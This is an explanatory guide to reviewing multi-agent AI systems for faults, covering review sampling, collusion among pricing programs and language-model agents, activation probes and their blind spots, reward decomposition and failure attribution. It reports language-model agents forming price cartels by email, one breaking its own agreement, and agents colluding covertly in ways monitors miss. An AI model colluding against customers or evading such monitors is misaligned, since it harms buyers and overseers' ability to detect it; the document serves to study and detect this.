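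Showing every agent may add little when reviewers are judging the whole group. In a second experiment, Walker asked 26 people to predict where a swarm of 256 robots would end up. Their predictions overlapped with the true area by 50.5% when they saw every robot and by 51.2% when they saw only the swarm's center and two outlines, one around the whole swarm and one around its middle half. Most people still preferred to see every robot. The right display depends on the fault the reviewer is looking for, since an outline would not show two robots that keep passing a parcel back and forth.

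Outcomes can also reveal a fault that is spread across the group. If the robots deliver everything to the nearest station, workers at the other stations will run out of parcels and know that something is wrong, even if nobody has watched the robots. In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), people judged whether faulty robots had affected a swarm as a whole. They were right 55% of the time in the first scenario but 96% and 89% of the time in the next two, after they had seen more of how the swarm carried out its tasks. New reviewers may need to see normal operation for a while before they can judge the group reliably.

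But a whole-group view hides faults that involve only a few agents. According to Jiang and colleagues, people notice a change in the number of objects on a screen when the change reaches about 10% to 15% of the total, so they would notice an increase from 20 to 25 but not from 20 to 21. By that standard, a reviewer looking at 100 robots might notice if 15 disappeared into a corner but would probably not notice if two did. The fault would also be hard to notice in the group's output, since two robots that deliver nothing new reduce the output of a hundred by only about 2%.

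### Agents that share one policy

Developers often train one policy and run many copies of it, as OpenAI did with the five heroes in Dota 2. The team then does not need to watch every agent, however many are running, because a fault in the policy can show up in any copy.

Extra copies even provide more evidence. If each copy has a 1% chance of showing a fault in an episode, the fault appears somewhere in 1% of episodes with one agent but in 63% of episodes with 100, assuming the copies meet independent situations. A reviewer with d = 0.23 still needs to watch one agent for one episode 1,301 times to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. But if the reviewer can follow four copies at once without losing accuracy, 326 episodes are enough.

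This is a good reason not to panic about the number of agents, but copies of a policy behave alike only in similar situations, and their situations differ. The robot next to the broken scanner may be the only one that learns what the scanner does, or the only one able to exploit it. So the reviewer should watch copies that work in different places and conditions, not just the nearest four.

Language-model agents can differ more, because developers can give the same trained model different instructions, tools and past messages. A planner and a critic that run on the same model may still need separate reviews.

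Running more copies can also create situations that don't arise in smaller groups. Ten robots may never form a queue, so a habit of waiting for others to go first may be harmless. A hundred robots may block every aisle, and the same habit may then stop all work. The team would learn little about this from reviewing ten copies. The reviewer needs some episodes with as many agents as the system will use, even if most of the review covers episodes with fewer.

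### Pairs that never meet

Counting every pair also overestimates the work, because most agents in a large system probably have little to do with one another. If each of 100 robots exchanges parcels with five others during a shift, only 250 of the 4,950 possible pairs have exchanges to review. A program can list those pairs from the delivery log before anyone watches a replay.

The reviewer can then follow interactions instead of picking every agent at random. Suppose ten pairs of robots are in the parcel loop. A reviewer who follows four random robots has about a 1.2% chance of watching both robots in at least one pair. A reviewer who follows one random robot and everyone it exchanges parcels with has a 20% chance, because 20 of the 100 robots are in a loop. With d = 0.23, a 95% chance of catching the fault would take about 1,070 shifts by the first method and 64 by the second.

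However, agents can affect each other without direct contact. The two pricing programs that drove up the price of a biology book interacted only through the prices they set. Agents that read from and write to a shared message board can all influence one another. Before ruling out a pair, a team should list the agents' direct exchanges and everything they share, including files, queues, prices and space.

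Some teams of agents are already too large for anyone to read everything they write. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that ran at the same time and could communicate with each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them, the group found a proof resolving a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI used a model that was still in training but does not say that the agents learned to coordinate by training together, so the run is an example of the scale a reviewer may face, not of a joint training bug.

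Work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. One person spending ten seconds on each message would need 7,500 hours to read them all. Reading all the output at 250 words per minute would take 6.5 million hours, or more than 3,000 years of full-time work, assuming a token is three-quarters of a word.

The number of messages also limits how many pairs of agents could have communicated directly. A group of 10,000 has 49,995,000 pairs. If each message had only one recipient, at most 5.4% of those pairs could have exchanged one. The share could be much higher if messages went to many agents at once, but OpenAI does not say whether they did.

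In this case, a computer could check the outcome. Another OpenAI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which software can verify every step, so nobody had to read 2.7 million messages to know that the proof was correct. But a correct proof doesn't show whether some agents were idle or did something they shouldn't have. Someone or something still has to look at the agents' behavior to find that out, and OpenAI says it kept monitoring in place throughout.

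### Choosing what reviewers see

When there is too much to watch, a team can direct reviewers to the episodes most likely to contain a fault, which raises p in the formula. If an automatic filter raises the share of reviewed episodes that show the fault from 1% to 10%, a reviewer with d = 0.23 needs to watch 129 episodes instead of 1,301.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest whose participants used AI agents. The organizers could not inspect every submission by hand and still keep the leaderboard moving, so they built a tool with OpenAI's coding agent to sort the submissions. They also noticed that when a submission outside the rules got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied the idea. Copying makes a fault more common and so easier to catch, but a team that relies on this will tend to find the fault after it has spread.

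A filter raises p only for the kinds of fault it detects. A program that flags collisions won't flag two robots passing a parcel back and forth, so reviewers who watch only flagged episodes may never see that fault. A team can reduce this risk by having reviewers spend part of their time on randomly chosen episodes.

Suppose reviewers have time for 400 episodes, and they take 320 from the filter and 80 at random. With d = 0.23, they have a greater than 99.9% chance of catching a fault at least once if it appears in 10% of the filtered episodes. If a fault appears in 1% of all episodes but never in the filtered ones, they have a 17% chance of catching it. Choosing all 400 at random would raise that to 60%. Since 320 filtered episodes are far more than the team needs to catch the first fault, it could replace 190 of them with random ones. This would keep about a 95% chance of catching the first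 fault and raise the chance for the second to 46%.

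## Checking for collusion when each agent looks normal

A reviewer can watch the right agents in the right episodes and still miss collusion, because each action may have an innocent explanation. A kiosk may charge $3 for a bottle of water because it has high rent, many customers, or an understanding with the kiosk next door. The price is the same in all three cases, and only the way the two kiosks respond to each other differs. A reviewer therefore has to examine those responses, and may have to intervene to prompt them. Economists have developed a good way to do this with pricing programs.

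### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller was a program that chose one of 15 prices in every period and received its own profit as its reward. The programs could not send messages, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

They learned by Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which each program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates how much profit will follow, now and later, from charging a certain price in a certain situation. Here, the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program corrected the entry it had just used:

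new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much one new experience changes the estimate, and δ sets how much weight the program gives to profit one period later. Calvano and colleagues mostly used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the price with the highest estimate. A session ended when that price had stayed the same for both programs, in every situation, for 100,000 periods.

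The researchers then compared the sellers' profits with two benchmarks:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each seller earns when both choose their best price against the other in a single round. Monopoly profit is what each would earn if they set prices to maximize their combined profit. If competitive profit were $100 and monopoly profit were $150, sellers earning $140 each would be 80% of the way from the first to the second, so Δ would be 80%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the average Δ ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 85% for the combination the researchers studied most closely.

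A reviewer looking for identical prices would have missed most of this collusion. With those settings, both sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28% of 1,000 sessions. In 37% they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest at least one price moved in a cycle.

High profits don't prove collusion either, because the programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would win customers. Calvano and colleagues point out that Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found weak competition even among programs with no memory of past actions, which can't respond to what a rival did. So Calvano's team also tested programs for which collusion shouldn't work. When the programs gave little weight to future profit (δ = 0.35), Δ fell to 16%, and much of that could have come from limiting them to 15 prices. Programs without memory also earned only slightly more than the competitive profit.

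### Forcing one seller to undercut

A more direct test was to make one seller break ranks:

1. Let both programs finish learning, and record the prices they settle on.
2. Force one program to charge a lower price for a single period.
3. Give it back control. The other program uses its learned policy throughout.
4. Follow both prices until they settle, and calculate whether the cut raised or lowered the first program's long-run profit.

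For example, suppose the product cost each seller 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and both sellers were charging 1.78. In the period after one program was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The program that had been forced to cut also charged a low price once it regained control of its pricing. Both prices then rose gradually, and in most cases recovered after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced that program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

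Economists call the period of low prices a punishment because it removes the incentive to undercut. Lowering a price in response is not enough to show collusion, since an honest competitor may also do so when a rival cuts its price. But honest competition makes it harder to explain why both programs then returned to prices well above the competitive level. When the forced cut was small, both programs also cut their prices further before raising them again. If they had been drifting back to their usual prices, the prices would have started rising immediately.

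Developers can run the same test on other trained agents if they can override an agent's action, even without understanding how the policies work. The test also scales better than watching every pair. With 100 agents, they can force each one in turn to depart from the group's behavior and record how the other 99 respond, which takes 100 tests instead of watching 4,950 pairs. If the environment is random, they need to repeat each test and compare the results with runs in which they forced nothing.

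The test is most useful when an agent could gain by leaving the arrangement, because then something has to discourage it from leaving. Neither of the two warehouse robots that keep redelivering the same parcel would gain by leaving. If a developer forced robot B to leave one delivered parcel alone, robot A would earn fewer points but have no reason to retaliate. Finding no retaliation therefore doesn't rule out collusion.

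### Two, three and four sellers

In the pricing experiment, collusion decreased as the number of sellers grew, but it remained substantial. Δ was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Punishments tended to be longer and harsher with more sellers.

Some of the decline may reflect poorer learning. Each program's table grew from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, but the researchers did not increase random exploration. When they gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, Δ rose to nearly 75%. The decline also seems slower than among people. Early laboratory experiments often found unspoken collusion between two human sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, though some later experiments found more.

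There is similar evidence for language models. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites Keppo and colleagues (2025), who found that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when their algorithms were more varied.

The risk of collusion in a market depends on how many sellers compete for the same customers, so these results don't show that a system with hundreds of agents is safe. If 100 pricing agents work in 50 towns, with two in each, the system has 50 two-seller markets, the kind where Calvano and colleagues found the most collusion. Before a review, a team should count how many agents compete or trade in each part of the system, as well as the total.

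### Price-fixing by email

Language models can also keep prices high without being told to collude. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), who found that pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level. When such agents can message each other, a reviewer may also have those messages as evidence.

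The testing company Andon Labs runs the simulation Vending-Bench Arena, in which language models operate competing vending machines at the same location. The models can email one another, trade goods and send money, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organized a price cartel. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals and set prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

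The published evidence came from what the model wrote. Inc. quotes a message in which Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating with another, and Futurism quotes its comment "My pricing coordination worked!" A reviewer who saw only the sales figures would have known that water cost $3 but not the reason for that price.

In a July 2026 round, one agent proposed a price agreement and then broke it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

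On a price chart, this would look like ordinary competition, with one seller a cent cheaper than the others. But $2.14 was 43% above cost, and the emails show that Sol had proposed the minimum price before undercutting it. Sol finished with the most money, about $7,400, compared with about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. One round can't show whether breaking the agreement helped it win.

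Andon Labs also compared how often models collude. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says Claude Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, but less often than earlier models. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the company's other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to collude.

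Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which could explain part of the difference. But its rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high after Andon Labs adjusted for the number of emails. Reviewers should make the same adjustment, because a raw count of suspicious messages makes any agent that sends more messages look worse.

These results don't show that joint training caused the collusion. The models came from different companies, and the setup encouraged them to put profit first. *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the Arena prompt for that model threatened to shut down less profitable agents. The cartels are still useful examples of what to look for in a log. A reviewer can put messages and prices on the same timeline and check whether prices move together soon after agents email each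 other.

### Reading the log or reading the model

Collusion is easiest to catch when agents openly discuss fixing prices. Some covert coordination doesn't appear in the text at all, so researchers have also looked for it in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. They use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect collusion from those numbers.

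Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test this approach. Its main part has 50 scenarios in which four language-model agents discuss a decision and vote. The researchers ran each scenario once with honest agents and once with two of the agents told to push for the worse option and given a private channel for planning. They trained probes on these discussions, then tested the probes, without retraining them, on six other kinds of task, such as code review, and on a card game in which two players secretly coordinated.

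The performance measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the card game, the best probe method reached at least 0.99 on each of four models. Claude models reading only the conversation couldn't separate collusive games from honest ones without examples of the kind of coordination involved. When given examples from the probes' training data instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

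The probes did less well on the six other tasks. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs on Llama 3.1 70B. This figure is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1% rate. A detector that raises false alarms in 8% of honest runs would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 36 honest runs.

### What the probes detect

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that such probes mostly detect that an agent was instructed to collude, not that it decided to. They reused the 50 scenarios with groups of three to eight agents and added agents that resembled colluders but weren't. Some received the same instruction but refused, while others coordinated privately for an honest purpose.

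A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from agents that had refused to collude (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe whose honest examples included refusers and honest coordinators. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model read. The probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders had the instruction but never acted on it.

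Timing had also made detection look easier than it was. A rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it couldn't detect collusion earlier because there were no votes to flag. The table shows how well several monitors detected collusion before the vote, when an alarm could still have prevented harm.

| Monitor | Collusion attempts caught with 1% false alarms | AUROC |
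|---|---|---|
| Classifier that knows which option each agent supported in public | 5% | 0.68 |
| Best language model reading the public conversation | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained by the NARCBench method | 6% | 0.78 |
| Probe trained with refusers and honest coordinators as honest examples | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices to join or refuse | 45% | 0.91 |

In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, which helps explain why monitors that read the conversation did badly. A language model reading the same conversations caught 25%, so Mohsin and Rahman are too pessimistic in treating the 5% in the first row as a limit on what the public record can reveal. Tone and wording probably contain evidence that a list of positions leaves out.

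The probe trained on agents' own choices may be the most informative one for finding training bugs, because agents that learn to collude from a faulty reward have no instruction for a probe to detect. All the agents in this probe's main training data had the same instruction, so it had to learn something other than whether an agent had received one.

Mohsin and Rahman came closer to that situation by training a collusive goal into a model, using messages from agents that had colluded when instructed to. Both the 86% probe and the 45% probe ranked the trained agents well above honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.928. But at the alarm thresholds set in the earlier tests, the 86% probe also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. The 45% probe flagged no honest runs but caught only 14% of the collusive ones.

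Results are less encouraging when nobody has asked the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues used a task from Shi and colleagues (2026) in which two agents judge each other's work, but a bug stops them from sending each other enough of that work to check. They counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds, usually because it approved work it couldn't verify. Three of the five probe methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. The agents' explanations and reflections contained an open statement of collusion in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have shown poor judgment rather than colluded.

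Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on episodes released by Shi and colleagues, and it also performed at chance. However, a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. The two studies used different episodes, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that reviewers should read what agents say to each other as well as how they justify their decisions.

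### False alarms from honest coordination

Agents on a team are supposed to coordinate, so a monitor that reacts to any coordination would be of little use. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that had refused and 76% of honest coordinators. It flagged only 19% of agents with no special instructions, so it would have looked much better in a test that used only those agents as the honest group. Honest coordinators also caused the worst false alarms for the probe trained on agents' choices, which responded more to private agreement than to secret intent.

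Even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when collusion is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 episodes contain collusion. With a 1% false alarm rate, the probe that catches 45% of attempts would find four or five of them but also flag about 100 honest episodes, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real. At a stricter threshold, with a 0.1% false alarm rate, the same probe caught 24% of attempts. It would find two or three of the ten episodes and raise about ten false alarms, which a small team could review more easily.

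A team should also set the threshold using data from its own system. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the 86% probe between committee votes and code reviews without changing its threshold, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. Resetting the threshold requires only honest episodes, which are much easier to collect than examples of collusion. Those episodes should include groups of agents that coordinate closely for good reasons.

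The number of possible groups roughly doubles with each added agent, but a monitor that scores every agent doesn't have to check every group. For any group size, the most suspicious group consists of the agents with the highest scores, so software can sort the agents by score and check one group of each size. This helps only if the colluders' individual scores are unusual, and Mohsin and Rahman tested this method with no more than eight agents. Probes also require access to every model's internals, which developers don't have when they use a closed model through another company's service.

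### Removing the gain from working together

Developers can also try to make collusion unprofitable, as OpenAI did with its subtraction in Dota 2:

adjusted reward = own reward − average reward of the other team

In a hypothetical ball game between a Blue team and a Red team, every player on a team earns a point when the team takes the ball from the other side. The designers want the teams to compete, but both teams could earn more points by repeatedly handing the ball back so that the other can take it again.

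| What happens | Points per Blue player | Points per Red player | Blue's adjusted reward | Red's adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams play normally | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep handing the ball back | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Both hand it back until Blue keeps it and scores a goal worth 5 | 35 | 30 | 5 | −5 |

Handing the ball back raises each player's reward from 8 to 30 without the subtraction. Subtracting makes the two gains cancel, and a team can do better only by getting ahead of the other. Either team can then gain by keeping the ball, which also makes the arrangement unstable.

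The subtraction doesn't correct the underlying reward bug. If only Blue discovers a simulator fault worth 20 points, its adjusted reward still rises by 20. Subtraction also works less well with more than two teams. Suppose Blue and Red earn 30 points each by passing the ball between themselves while a Green team earns 8. If each team's reward is its own points minus the average of the other two, Blue and Red get 30 − 19 = 11 each and Green gets 8 − 30 = −22. Colluding still raises Blue's and Red's rewards, and it lowers Green's.

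Among agents that should work together, the subtraction gives each a reason to block the others and penalizes helping. Suppose two warehouse crews, Blue and Red, serve the same customers, and Blue can give up one delivery to clear a blocked aisle, which lets Red make three more. The warehouse gains two deliveries, but Blue's adjusted reward falls by four. In a cooperative task, removing the loophole itself is better, for example by rewarding each parcel only once.

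### Measures from human markets

Idowu and colleagues looked for other remedies among the methods people use against cartels and corrupt bidding. They sorted these methods into five groups and proposed a counterpart for AI agents in each.

| Measure | Example among people | Possible counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines and bans from bidding | Take away reward, tools or access after collusion |
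| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first company to confess | Reward the first agent that reports or breaks an arrangement |
| Monitoring and auditing | Software that looks for suspicious bids | Record messages and actions, and audit some episodes at random |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Limit what agents can see of one another, and mix different kinds of agent |
| Governance | Independent observers at bid meetings | Keep the team that trains the agents from setting the alarm thresholds |

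Most of these counterparts are proposals, but some have supporting evidence. Idowu and colleagues cite Chica and colleagues (2024), who penalized simulated sellers for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell close to zero as the penalty increased. A developer would have to use such a rule carefully, since it could also punish a seller with higher costs.

Hiding information may help because colluding sellers need to know when a rival has stopped colluding. Consistent with this, Calvano and colleagues found that their programs priced almost competitively when they had no memory of past prices. But agents on a team often need the hidden information to do their jobs, so this measure suits competitors better.

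Leniency toward defectors could make retaliation against them ineffective. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a European Commission fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to. For pricing programs, Banerjee (2023) proposed guaranteeing revenue to the first seller that cuts its price if the others then retaliate. If this works, sellers return to competitive prices and the guarantee is never paid. However, Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and breaking the arrangement to collect the reward.

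All five measures depend on distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. Developers can make this easier by writing down before training which agents may share information, what they may agree on, and who must not be left worse off.

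## Tracing a fault to an agent or a part of the reward

When a reviewer reports that something looks wrong, developers still have to find the cause before they can fix it. Suppose a supervisor sees that packing station 4 keeps running out of parcels. Several faults could produce this failure. The reward may ignore which station receives a parcel. A collision penalty may keep the robots out of the narrow aisle that leads to station 4. The robots may get no information about what the station has ordered, or two of them may be redelivering old parcels somewhere else. Each fault needs a different repair, but the supervisor can't tell which one is responsible by watching station 4 alone.

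A fault is harder to trace to one agent when agents react to one another. If robots A and B meet in an aisle and each waits for the other, moving either one would clear the aisle, so both look responsible. If they have instead broken down one behind the other, moving only one leaves the aisle blocked, so neither looks responsible when developers test them one at a time. B may also have learned to wait because an earlier version of A drove into it during training, and that version no longer appears in any replay.

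### Splitting an agent's predictions by reward component

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a second network alongside the policy to predict the total reward that will follow an action, as the pricing programs' tables do. This prediction, called the action's value and written Q, explains little on its own. Slides by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) for *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* give the example of an agent that prefers one action because its value is 243.7 and the alternative's is 239.3.

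Their remedy, value decomposition, is to keep a separate prediction for each component of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of m components, the value is too:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, Qᵢ is the future reward the network expects from component i, and wᵢ is that component's weight. A warehouse robot choosing between two routes might have these predictions, with every weight equal to 1:

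| Reward component | Narrow aisle | Wide aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 12 | 8 |
| Collisions | −9 | −2 |
| Keeping the battery charged | 50 | 50 |
| Total value | 53 | 56 |

The robot takes the wide aisle. Without the collision penalty, the totals would be 62 and 58 and the robot would take the narrow aisle, so the penalty determines the choice. The battery component is by far the largest, but it doesn't affect the choice because it is the same on both routes.

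Robots often choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to steer, so MacGlashan and colleagues measure influence by how steeply the predictions change around the chosen action:

influence of component i = λ × length of (∇Q − ∇Q without component i)

The gradient, ∇Q, gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the value fastest, and the rate of that increase. λ is a fixed step size. Because Q is a sum, removing component i removes only that component's weighted gradient. A component therefore has high influence when its prediction depends strongly on the agent's next action. Developers can divide each influence by the total and plot the resulting shares over an episode or over all of training.

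### A walking robot that stood still

In one of the paper's cases, a simulated two-legged robot had to cross rough ground. It earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for falling, with smaller terms for effort and head movement. Early in training, agents tended to stand still. An observer could have reported this, but could not have told whether the cause was the reward, the robot's sensory input or the learning algorithm.

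The decomposed predictions showed that the falling penalty initially had a much larger share of influence than the forward reward, and that the order reversed as the agents improved. The predicted forward reward was also close to zero early on, so the agents were not moving and were not predicted to move. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the penalty was discouraging exploration. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so it learns about falling first and stops trying the movements that would teach it to walk.

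They tested this explanation by starting the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raising it to 1 during training. Over ten trials, agents trained this way made more forward progress early on than agents with a constant weight. The penalty was reasonable but too strong early in training. The case shows a quicker diagnosis rather than the rescue of a failed project, because the algorithm eventually learned good policies for this task without the change.

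Another case had a cause outside the reward. For an agent controlling a simulated spacecraft, predictions of the landing reward stayed flat just before the reward arrived. The simulator gave the reward many steps after touchdown, and the observations did not change during the wait, so the agent could not tell how close the reward was. Adding a timer to the observations improved the predictions, while increasing the landing reward would not have addressed the cause.

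The method needs a reward that is a sum of separate components, and it works best with algorithms that learn Q. It describes only the current policy, so developers can't use it to predict what the agent would do after retraining with different weights. The predictions can also be wrong. The spacecraft's network sometimes predicted a positive reward from crashing, even though that component could never be positive. Learning many predictions is also harder than learning one. A simple version of the method performed significantly worse than the ordinary algorithm across eight tasks until the researchers made two adjustments.

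For reward bugs, the most serious gap is that nobody can measure the influence of a component missing from the reward. If the robots carry every parcel to the nearest station, the delivery component will dominate as the designers intended, so measuring its influence won't reveal the fault. A component can also go unnoticed when it is grouped with others. OpenAI's level-25 penalty would have stood out in a separate column but not in a general column for experience.

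All the paper's examples have a single agent. In a team, the influence measure could show that the delivery reward mostly drives robot A's choices, but not that robot B created the situation A is responding to. Developers could split the team's reward by who earned it, so that A's network predicts the reward from its own deliveries separately from the reward from B's. That might expose the parcel loop, though MacGlashan and colleagues did not test it. With ten reward components and 100 robots, each robot's network would need to make 1,000 predictions.

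### Naming the responsible agent and step

Developers of language-model teams usually have no such predictions and must work from the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When dataset to study how well people and models can trace failures this way. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that answered questions by searching the web and reading files. For each failure, three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

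The experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, even though most of the logs had ten steps or fewer. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those to settle them.

The definition also affects which agent is blamed. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the rule in Who&When, the first agent is responsible because its mistake came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Neither answer is more correct, and a developer might want to repair both agents. But two reviewers who follow different rules will disagree even if they understand the log equally well.

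People agree fairly well when they share a rule. Chen's annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled 536 failures and all chose the same point in the log 74% of the time. These annotators knew that each run had failed. People agree much less when they also have to find the faults. For *MASIF* (2026), two people separately audited 45 logs that a language model had already checked. Together they found 21 more faults, only five of which both had found.

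Failures are also easier to trace when a team logs what its agents received as well as what they wrote. Who&When mostly contains what agents wrote, not the instructions and messages they received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably trace at least 21% of its failures for that reason. In their own set of 220 failures, an automatic method found the right step 30% of the time with full records and 17% without the inputs and system descriptions.

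### Naming the kind of fault

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong in such teams as well as where. Experts spent more than 20 hours each reading logs and developed MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The experts agreed with each other on the labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, and a language model applying the same list agreed with them at 0.77. The full collection has 1,642 labeled logs.

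A MAST label may not identify the cause of a failure. An agent may lack a fact it needed because a teammate withheld it, the agent ignored the message, or the system dropped part of the conversation. MAST's 14 kinds of failure also come from teams that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that three of them, including lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own private record.

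### How well models trace faults

Zhang and colleagues gave the Who&When logs to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The best method for naming the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step where the error occurred was right 14.2% of the time. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and step accuracy was almost zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps.

*Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) improved on this by narrowing the search first. A model uses two simple rules to list a few suspicious steps, then rereads the log with those steps flagged and picks one. The first rule flags an agent that exceeds its role, such as an assistant that ends the task when only the coordinator may do so. The second flags a coordinator that repeats a command, since repetition often means the first attempt failed. In one log, GPT-4o had blamed a warning at step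 22. By following the repeated command back, it instead chose step 4, where an agent had extracted incomplete data from a document.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports more recent results, obtained with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The table compares methods that were not given the right answer to the team's question. The short logs come from automatically assembled teams. The long logs average about 50 steps and come from a team that people designed.

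| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, narrowing first (Sun and colleagues) | 68% | 33% | 63% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5, one step at a time | 54% | 42% | 59% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |

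Much of the progress comes from better models. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5 in the same step-by-step method raised step accuracy from 15% to 42% on short logs and from 9% to 26% on long ones. Narrowing the search helped mainly on long logs. On short ones, flagging random steps worked almost as well as flagging suspicious ones (32% against 33%). Even on long logs, the five flagged steps included the decisive error only 43% of the time, so a reviewer who read only those five would miss most decisive errors.

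The number of agents seems to matter as well. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tested on several collections of failed runs, but it left out the single-agent runs in one of them, Who&When Pro, because models already trace nearly all of those failures. The full Who&When Pro collection contains 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made each one by inserting a controlled error into a successful run and keeping it only if the run then failed. The true cause is therefore known, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a habit that agents learned in training.

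High scores can also come from a shortcut. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied a customer-service agent and found that always blaming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. This worked because most of the agent's failures had no decisive step. The agent gave up while success was still possible, and by convention the label went to the step where it stopped. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, they could confirm in only 66 that a particular step had made success impossible. An idle warehouse robot similarly has no single moment at which it goes wrong. A form for tracing faults should therefore allow the answer "no single step".

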